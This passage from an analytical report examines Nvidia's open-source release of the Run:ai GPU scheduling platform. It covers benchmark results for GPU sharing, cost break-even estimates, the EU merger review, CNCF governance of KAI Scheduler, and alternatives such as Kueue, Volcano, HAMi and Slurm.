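Nvidia calls the increase in response times modest. These results are better than those from the two-model test, and the comparison is fairer because the same services ran in both setups. But the three services still need two physical GPUs, so the company saves one GPU in three until it finds other work for the free half of a GPU.

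The services performed poorly when traffic rose, because a fixed fraction of a GPU limits the memory for each conversation's data (the KV cache). With its fixed fraction, the 30B model handled only four requests at a time, at 721 tokens per second, and became unstable beyond that.

Nvidia then switched to dynamic fractions, which guaranteed the 30B model 65% of a GPU and let it use up to 75%. The model sustained 1,025 tokens per second with 256 simultaneous requests, 1.4 times its previous best. With 64 long requests at once, Mistral-7B's median time to complete a request fell from 5.2 to 3.1 seconds.

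These gains may come more from using tight fractions than from making them dynamic. The three services' limits were 40%, 50% and 75% of a GPU, or 1.65 GPUs in total, so fixed fractions of those sizes would fit on the same two physical GPUs. Nvidia reports no test of that simpler setup. It also doesn't compare the dynamic fractions with whole GPUs under heavy load, so its post doesn't show how much performance the services lost by sharing at peak times.

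### Memory swap against a cold start

For models that people use only occasionally, Nvidia compared memory swap, which keeps idle models in main memory, with shutting each model down and restarting it on demand.

With 128-token prompts, users waited 75 to 93 seconds for the first token after a full restart and 1.2 to 1.6 seconds with swap. With 2,048-token prompts, the wait was 158 to 180 seconds after a restart and about 4 seconds with swap. Nvidia describes swap as 44 to 61 times faster.

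Waiting a few seconds is better than waiting a minute or more, but the ratios depend on a very slow baseline. Faster loading with Model Streamer would shorten the restart and reduce swap's advantage. Longer prompts also added at least 80 seconds to a restart but only two or three seconds with swap. Prompt processing can't explain that difference, so something else about the restarts must have changed.

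### The open release still lacks a benchmark

All of these sharing results come from Run:ai's earlier, proprietary technology. Nvidia says the Nebius benchmark used version 2.24 and that Run:ai itself provides the fractions. The NIM post doesn't name a version, but the dynamic fractions and memory swap that Nvidia tested both belong to the older method. The tests therefore don't measure the CUDA 13.4 limits that the open release uses, or Snapshot, which replaces swap.

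MPS could improve or worsen these results because it lets workloads run at the same time instead of taking turns. Two models that each leave part of the GPU unused might produce more tokens, but they might also compete more directly for memory bandwidth. The old tests are therefore a weak guide to response times under MPS, though they still give a reasonable idea of how much memory these models need.

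According to Razzaq, Nvidia published no benchmark of the whole platform with the October release. Such a test would have to run several teams' training jobs, notebooks and inference services for weeks, with and without Run:ai, and compare the amount of work completed. GPU fractions are only one part of the platform, and quotas and gang scheduling probably matter more to an organization that mostly trains large models.

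### Alibaba's Aegaeon

Some evidence comes from outside Nvidia and its partners. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Peking University and Alibaba for the SOSP conference on operating systems, describes a system that Alibaba built for its online model marketplace. The study is independent of Nvidia, but Alibaba was testing its own system.

The marketplace offers many models that few people use, and each must be available at any time. Aegaeon lets several of them take turns on one GPU. Earlier systems usually waited for a model to finish its current answers before loading another. Aegaeon can switch after any token, so a request for an unpopular model doesn't have to wait for a popular one to finish a long answer. Switching that often is practical only because Aegaeon reuses parts of the running inference engine and manages memory itself, which cut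 the overhead of a switch by 97%.

In a trial in the marketplace, the number of GPUs needed to serve dozens of models fell from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%.

The trial shows that pooling can save many GPUs in a real service, but Run:ai users are unlikely to save the same percentage. Alibaba had dozens of models with sparse traffic, and their peaks rarely coincided. A company with three busy models has far less idle time to pool. The techniques also differ, because Aegaeon schedules models token by token, while Run:ai gives each workload a share of GPU memory and doesn't control the inference engine inside it. Run:ai's memory swap is closer to Aegaeon's approach, but it moves models when a request arrives instead of scheduling every token.

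### When sharing saves money

The H100 results allow a rough estimate of how much capacity each model loses when it shares a GPU. A model with its own GPU served about 159 users (10,200 ÷ 64), while each of two models sharing a GPU served 139 (17,792 ÷ 128).

A company running two chat models with up to 100 users each would need two GPUs without sharing but only one with it, which would halve its GPU costs. If each model had 150 users, one GPU per model would still be enough, but a single shared GPU would not, because its limit is 139 users per model. The company would then need a second shared GPU and save nothing.

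Rounding up to whole GPUs matters less for larger services. With 1,000 users per model, the company needs seven GPUs for each model if the models don't share GPUs. That makes 14 in all, or 10,080 GPU-hours over 30 days. The table shows the effect of having both models share every GPU, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Users each model can serve on a shared GPU | GPUs | GPU-hours in 30 days | Change in monthly cost |
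|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 8 | 5,760 | $12,960 less |
| 80 | 13 | 9,360 | $2,160 less |
| 70 | 15 | 10,800 | $2,160 more |

The top row uses Nvidia's result. The lower rows show what could happen if the models interfere more with each other, or if the company promises faster answers and has to admit fewer users to each GPU. Waiting times apparently tripled in Nvidia's test, so a company with a strict limit on waiting times might well get the results in the lower rows.

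Apart from rounding, the break-even point is simple. If *k* models share each GPU and each keeps a fraction *r* of the users it could serve alone, then:

cost with sharing ÷ cost without sharing = 1 ÷ (*k* × *r*)

Two models must each keep more than half of their capacity, and four must each keep more than a quarter. In Nvidia's test, *r* was 139 ÷ 159, or 0.87, which gives a cost ratio of 0.57.

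The formula assumes that every model has enough users to fill its GPUs. Small services usually gain more from sharing, because without it a model with five users takes up a whole GPU. Memory is often the tighter limit for these services. The weights of an 8B model take 16 GB, so four such models leave only 16 GB of an 80 GB GPU for all their conversations.

The dollar amounts also assume that the company rents its GPUs and can stop paying for the ones it frees. If it owns them, freeing the six GPUs in the top row saves little more than the cost of their electricity until another team has work for them.

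## Nvidia's continuing control and the alternatives

Sharing can reduce the number of GPUs a company needs, but Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, now gives the sharing software away.

### Why Nvidia gave the software away

NVIDIA says it chose an open platform so that its partners and AI clouds can bring their own products to market faster. In its description of the DSX software, NVIDIA adds that partners can save months of development by reusing code it wrote for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service.

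The partners' work fits this explanation, since OpenNebula announced its integration on the day of the release. But Nvidia could have helped its partners without publishing the code. Mirantis had already automated the deployment of Run:ai while it was a commercial product, and Nvidia could have offered other partners free licenses. Publishing the code also lets partners change the software and sell the result without negotiating with Nvidia.

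Outside explanations mostly concern hardware sales. The analyst firm Futuriom argued in *Why NVIDIA's Acquisition of Run:ai Is a Great Move* (2024) that Run:ai strengthens Nvidia as a GPU supplier, even if the software is free, by helping customers get more out of expensive chips. It suggested that customers might need fewer GPUs for each project but order more overall as their projects succeed.

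The first half of this argument is plausible. Run:ai's list price was $2,600 per GPU per year, about a tenth of the $26,000 it costs to rent a GPU for a year at $3 an hour, so Nvidia loses little by giving up license revenue if free software makes its GPUs more attractive. The second half is harder to check. In Nvidia's test with two models per GPU, sharing cut the number of GPUs needed to 57% of the original number, so a customer would have to run about 75% more work before it needed as many GPUs as before. A company that is short of GPUs might add that much work within weeks, but one that already has idle GPUs probably wouldn't.

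Techzine's *Why is Nvidia open sourcing Run:ai, having just acquired it?* discusses the promise Run:ai made in December 2024 and offers two more explanations. One is that Nvidia needed to answer regulators' doubts. The promise may have been a gesture to regulators, but the European Commission had already approved the purchase without conditions, and Nvidia then took 22 months to publish the full platform.

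The other view is that open code poses no threat to Nvidia, because developers optimized AI tools for its chips long ago and competitors would have to catch up. This view has held up better. Anyone may now add support for other GPUs to Run:ai, but Nvidia's installation instructions still require Nvidia GPUs, and the new GPU fractions depend on CUDA.

Goodtech sees the release as an attempt to standardize AI data centers. Nvidia has since published more of the software these data centers need, which supports that reading.

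### The competition review

Run:ai's revenue was too small for the purchase to need EU approval automatically. Italy's competition authority used its power to call in smaller deals and then referred the case to the European Commission, which accepted it on 31 October 2024, according to Tech Monitor. The route mattered legally because, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition* explains, the European Court of Justice's Illumina/Grail judgment had just limited referrals of deals that national authorities had no power to review themselves.

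The Commission approved the deal on 20 December after examining whether Nvidia could use its strength in GPUs to shut out other orchestration software, for instance by making its GPUs work badly with that software. According to Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*, the Commission considered Nvidia dominant in data center GPUs but found that it had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to do this. It also found that Run:ai had no significant market position and that customers had enough alternatives. The press release, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces, calls Run:ai's revenue "negligible".

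Ten days earlier, the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) and other organizations had asked for an in-depth investigation. They argued that Run:ai could make Nvidia's GPUs perform better and reduce the cost of developing AI, which would reinforce Nvidia's dominance.

The Commission's findings about orchestration software don't fully answer this objection, which is about competition between GPU makers. A competitor's chip could become harder to sell if Nvidia's came with better software, even if every other scheduler kept working. But the purchase took nothing away from AMD's customers, because Run:ai supported only Nvidia GPUs before the deal, according to the *Summary of Key Developments* by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that worked on the clearance.

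The US Justice Department was also reviewing the purchase, according to *Nvidia Completes $700M Run:ai Acquisition*, a brief report from the trading news site FX Leaders. The report doesn't give the review's outcome, but Nvidia completed the purchase on 30 December.

### Who controls each part

Run:ai's code is in two GitHub organizations. KAI Scheduler, the GPU Fractioning Operator and KAI Resource Management are in `kai-scheduler`. The full platform and Workload Map are in `dsx-ai-factory`, which belongs to Nvidia.

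The CNCF hosts KAI Scheduler. Its project page dates the acceptance to 21 December 2025, three months before Nvidia announced it at KubeCon Europe. Smith describes only the scheduler as a CNCF project, so a company that wants a component outside Nvidia's control should confirm the status of the other two projects in `kai-scheduler` with the CNCF.

Hosting by the CNCF doesn't remove Nvidia's influence. KAI Scheduler's *Project Governance*, in a copy from May 2026, sets out who decides:

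- Anyone can propose a change.
- Approvers review and merge routine changes.
- Maintainers decide on major features and the project's direction, after asking for comments.
- The existing maintainers choose new ones, also after asking for comments.

The rules don't limit how many maintainers may work for one company. If most of them work for Nvidia, they can keep choosing colleagues as maintainers, and an outside company can't vote them out. The CNCF requires maintainers from at least two organizations before a project can graduate to its highest level. KAI is at the lowest level, so it doesn't have to meet this requirement yet.

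Nvidia describes the arrangement more favorably, saying in the CNCF post *The future of AI is community driven and open* (2026) that joining the Sandbox puts KAI's roadmap "under community direction rather than a product timeline". Outsiders do have some influence, since the maintainers merged HAMi's memory limits, but the maintainers have the final say, regardless of who employs them.

The CNCF page lists 1,031 contributors from 316 organizations, which seems high for a project with 805 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The count probably includes people who reported bugs or joined discussions, so it is weak evidence of who writes most of the code. In May 2026, KAI Scheduler's own list of adopters had four entries, and two of them, Run:ai and the robotics platform OSMO, were Nvidia's. Adopters add themselves to the list, so it leaves out companies that use KAI without reporting it.

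Nvidia decides which changes to accept into the `dsx-ai-factory` code. If a cloud provider writes support for AMD GPUs and Nvidia declines to merge it, the provider can publish its own version under the Apache license, but it then has to combine its changes with each new Nvidia release.

### The closed parts underneath

Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, since 2022. It supplies only compiled versions of the GPU's firmware, the MPS server and the rest of the driver that CUDA programs use, so outsiders can run these but can't read or change their source code.

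The new GPU fractions depend on these closed parts, even though the GPU Fractioning Operator is open. For example, the MPS server chooses which container to terminate when another needs its guaranteed memory back. If a new Nvidia driver changed how the server chooses, a company with its own version of Run:ai couldn't reverse the change. It could keep the old driver for a while, but new GPUs usually need a newer driver.

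HAMi-core offers some independence, because it is open source and doesn't need the new CUDA limits, but it still relies on Nvidia's closed driver.

### AMD and other accelerators

KAI Scheduler supports hardware from different makers, such as Nvidia and AMD GPUs, through DRA claims, according to its README for version 0.13.0 from March 2026. But the README also lists Nvidia's GPU Operator as a requirement for scheduling workloads that request GPUs, so ordinary GPU requests are evidently meant for Nvidia hardware.

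A feature list doesn't show how well a feature works, so before relying on KAI, an organization with AMD GPUs should check whether the scheduler counts them correctly toward quotas and can reclaim them.

| Part | Who controls it | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| KAI Scheduler | Its maintainers, under the CNCF | Nvidia, and AMD through DRA |
| GPU Fractioning Operator | `kai-scheduler` organization | Nvidia only, because it needs CUDA 13.4 |
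| KAI Resource Management | `kai-scheduler` organization | Sets quotas, so it depends on the scheduler |
| Workload Map | Nvidia | Describes workloads, not GPUs |
| Full Run:ai platform | Nvidia | Nvidia, according to its requirements |
| CUDA driver and MPS | Nvidia, partly closed | Nvidia only |

When Run:ai promised to open its code, it said doing so would let it extend the software to the whole AI ecosystem. KAI has since been extended to more of that ecosystem, but GPU fractions have not.

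### Kueue, Volcano, HAMi and Slurm

Each alternative does part of what Run:ai does, and organizations often combine them.

**Kueue** is a queueing system from Kubernetes' SIG Scheduling, the group that maintains the standard scheduler. It holds each job until its team has enough quota, then lets the standard scheduler place the pods. Teams can borrow unused quota from each other, and Kueue can stop jobs running on borrowed quota when the owner needs the GPUs.

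Because Kueue leaves placement to another program, a job can pass the quota check and still not fit, such as when it needs eight GPUs on one node and the free ones are split between two nodes. Kueue has an optional topology-aware mode that checks for this. KAI can also move other jobs to make room.

In a feature request on Red Hat's issue tracker, a customer asked for KAI because Kueue relies on the standard scheduler and lacks KAI's GPU features. DRA provides some of those features but lacks preemption. Kueue may make up for that, because it stops a job by suspending it, which ends the job's pods and should release their GPUs.

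**Volcano** is the alternative closest to KAI in function. It is also a Kubernetes scheduler hosted by the CNCF, and it provides gang scheduling, queues and fair sharing between teams. Both grew out of an older scheduler called kube-batch. Huawei started Volcano, which supports Huawei's Ascend AI chips as well as Nvidia GPUs.

**HAMi** focuses on sharing the devices themselves. 4paradigm, a Chinese AI company, began the project in 2021, according to CNCF's *Exploring cloud native projects in sandbox* (2025). HAMi can divide chips from several makers, so it suits clusters with mixed hardware. It doesn't manage quotas for a hierarchy of departments and projects, so a large organization would pair it with Volcano, Kueue or KAI.

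**Slurm** comes from supercomputing and doesn't need Kubernetes. A user submits a job with the number of nodes and GPUs it needs, and Slurm starts it when all of them are available. Slurm has long considered past use when ranking jobs, a feature Run:ai added only in version 2.24. It also supports AMD and Intel GPUs. Slurm suits an institute that mostly trains models, but is less suited to an inference service that has to run indefinitely and add copies when traffic rises.

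| Software | Team quotas | Starting pods together | Sharing one GPU | Hardware besides Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAI | Yes, with borrowing | Yes | Assigns fractions, but other software enforces them | AMD through DRA |
| Kueue with DRA | Yes, with borrowing | Admits whole jobs, but another scheduler places them | Depends on the DRA driver | Any maker with a DRA driver |
| Volcano | Yes, with borrowing | Yes | With an additional plugin | Yes, including Huawei |
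| HAMi | No hierarchy of teams | Needs another scheduler | Yes | Yes, from several makers |
| Slurm | Yes | Yes | Yes, with MPS, MIG or its own method | AMD and Intel |

None of the four fully replaces Run:ai's control plane. Teams that choose one usually have to get a web interface for researchers from another product, such as Red Hat's OpenShift AI, which includes Kueue.

Slurm is also less independent of Nvidia than it used to be. Nvidia announced on 15 December 2025 that it had bought SchedMD, Slurm's main developer. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025) reports that Slurm's developers founded SchedMD in 2010, that the company has several hundred customers, and that Nvidia didn't disclose the price. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires SchedMD to Manage AI Workload*, more than half of the world's ten fastest supercomputers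 use Slurm, as do more than half of the hundred fastest.

Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. If Nvidia broke that promise, other developers could continue the existing code, but many of the people who know it best now work for Nvidia. Nvidia bought Slurm's developer a year after the Commission cleared the Run:ai deal, partly because customers had alternatives. Nvidia does not own Kueue, Volcano or HAMi.

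### The DRA driver donation

Nvidia has given up more control over its DRA driver than over Run:ai. It announced the driver's donation in March 2026, and by July the driver belonged to SIG Node, the Kubernetes group responsible for the software on each node, according to CNCF's post.

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Red Hat and four other companies are working on the driver with Nvidia, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands*. Several of them run large numbers of Nvidia GPUs for customers and have a strong interest in a driver that works well with their services. Hosny (2026), in *Canonical welcomes NVIDIA’s donation of the GPU DRA driver to CNCF*, calls the donation a shift toward deeper standardization, but Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, is one of the collaborators and so isn't neutral.

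The driver also introduces ComputeDomains, which let GPUs on different nodes share memory over NVLink. A training job can request a group of these GPUs for as long as it runs. This makes Nvidia's rack-scale systems easier to use from Kubernetes, but it doesn't help with hardware that lacks NVLink.

DRA is vendor-neutral. AMD and Intel have their own DRA drivers, and a scheduler that understands DRA claims can work with their GPUs as well as Nvidia's. The donated driver, however, is for Nvidia GPUs. A company that switched from Nvidia to AMD would keep its scheduler and the general form of its claims, but it would need a different driver and would have to rewrite any claims that name Nvidia's device classes or features.

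Nvidia has also joined the CNCF's Governing Board and committed $4 million over three years so that projects can test on real GPUs instead of simulated ones. This helps small projects that can't afford the hardware, but it would help competing GPU makers only if the tests also ran on their chips.

### NVKE and NVKR

Run:ai needs an existing Kubernetes cluster. On 10 November 2026, four weeks after the Run:ai release, Nvidia published two projects for building and running such clusters. NVIDIA (2026) describes the division of work:

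- NVIDIA Kubernetes Recipes (NVKR) builds the operating system images, container images and packages that the nodes need, from tested combinations of software versions and GPU generations.
- NVIDIA Kubernetes Engine (NVKE) uses them to create and manage clusters, through an API that a cloud provider can offer to its customers.

To set up NVKE, a provider creates a management cluster on its own servers, which then creates a separate Kubernetes cluster for each customer, with its own control plane and groups of nodes. The provider publishes the versions it has tested, and the customer chooses one without preparing an operating system or matching it to a GPU driver. In Nvidia's setup, another DSX program, NVIDIA Infra Controller, supplies the servers.

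Both projects have an Apache 2.0 license, and a provider can use either one alone. They are public previews whose behavior may change between versions, and Nvidia doesn't yet recommend them for production.

Nvidia says the two projects won't replace mainstream Kubernetes distributions, the packaged versions that companies such as Red Hat sell. *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* (Kerner, 2026) observes that the projects and these distributions partly overlap. *NVIDIA expands Kubernetes opportunities for MSPs* (Vizard, 2026) lists eight companies that have pledged support. Five of them (Mirantis, OpenNebula, Rafay, Spectro Cloud and vCluster) are also among the eight Run:ai partners.

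These five sell software for managing Kubernetes. According to Sacra's investment research page *NVIDIA as Partner and Threat*, Spectro Cloud benefits from demand for Nvidia GPUs because most corporate AI clusters start with them. The risk is that as Nvidia packages more of the cluster software itself, some customers will prefer to get everything from Nvidia. Sacra considers neutrality Spectro Cloud's best defense, and notes that AMD's investment arm took part in Spectro Cloud's July 2026 funding round.

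Barkley reports that Nvidia donated OpenShell, a program for running AI agents securely, to the CNCF on the same day it introduced NVKE and NVKR. Nvidia has now given the CNCF a scheduler, a GPU driver and an agent runtime, while keeping the Run:ai platform and the cluster management software in its own organization. A foundation suits parts that many competing products use. But the parts Nvidia keeps are the ones a customer would find hardest to replace, because users, quotas and daily operations depend on them.

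### More choice or more dependence

The release arguably gives customers more choice. Before October, a company that disliked the price of Run:ai, or wanted a feature that Nvidia wouldn't add, could only negotiate or leave. It can now run the platform for free, hire another company to support it, change the code, or use one component without the rest. Cloud Native Now's opinion article *NVIDIA Is Putting Real Skin in the Open AI Game* argues that Nvidia's contributions could make AI workloads easier to run across different vendors' hardware and platforms.

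The case for dependence is that Nvidia's products become harder to replace as a customer adopts more of the stack. A provider could use NVKR for its node images, NVKE for its clusters, Run:ai for its users and CUDA for its GPU fractions. Each is free, and most are open, but Nvidia tests them together on its own GPUs. A provider that replaced one layer would lose some of the benefit of that testing, and switching to another company's GPUs would require replacing several layers at once.

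Suppose a university with 64 Nvidia GPUs can buy 16 AMD GPUs at a good price. KAI may be able to schedule both through DRA, but researchers can't use the new GPU fractions on the AMD machines. They also have to check that their programs run on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The university could manage both kinds of GPU with Kueue instead, but it would have to move its quotas and retrain its staff. If it had used Kueue from the start, it would have less to change, though its researchers would still have to test their programs on ROCm.

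The release makes it easier for customers to change who supports Run:ai, but does less to help them change GPU suppliers. This benefits customers that expect to keep buying from Nvidia. Those that want to buy from several chip makers have more reason to keep their quotas and job descriptions in software such as Kueue, and to use Nvidia's GPU fractions only for workloads they can easily move to whole GPUs.
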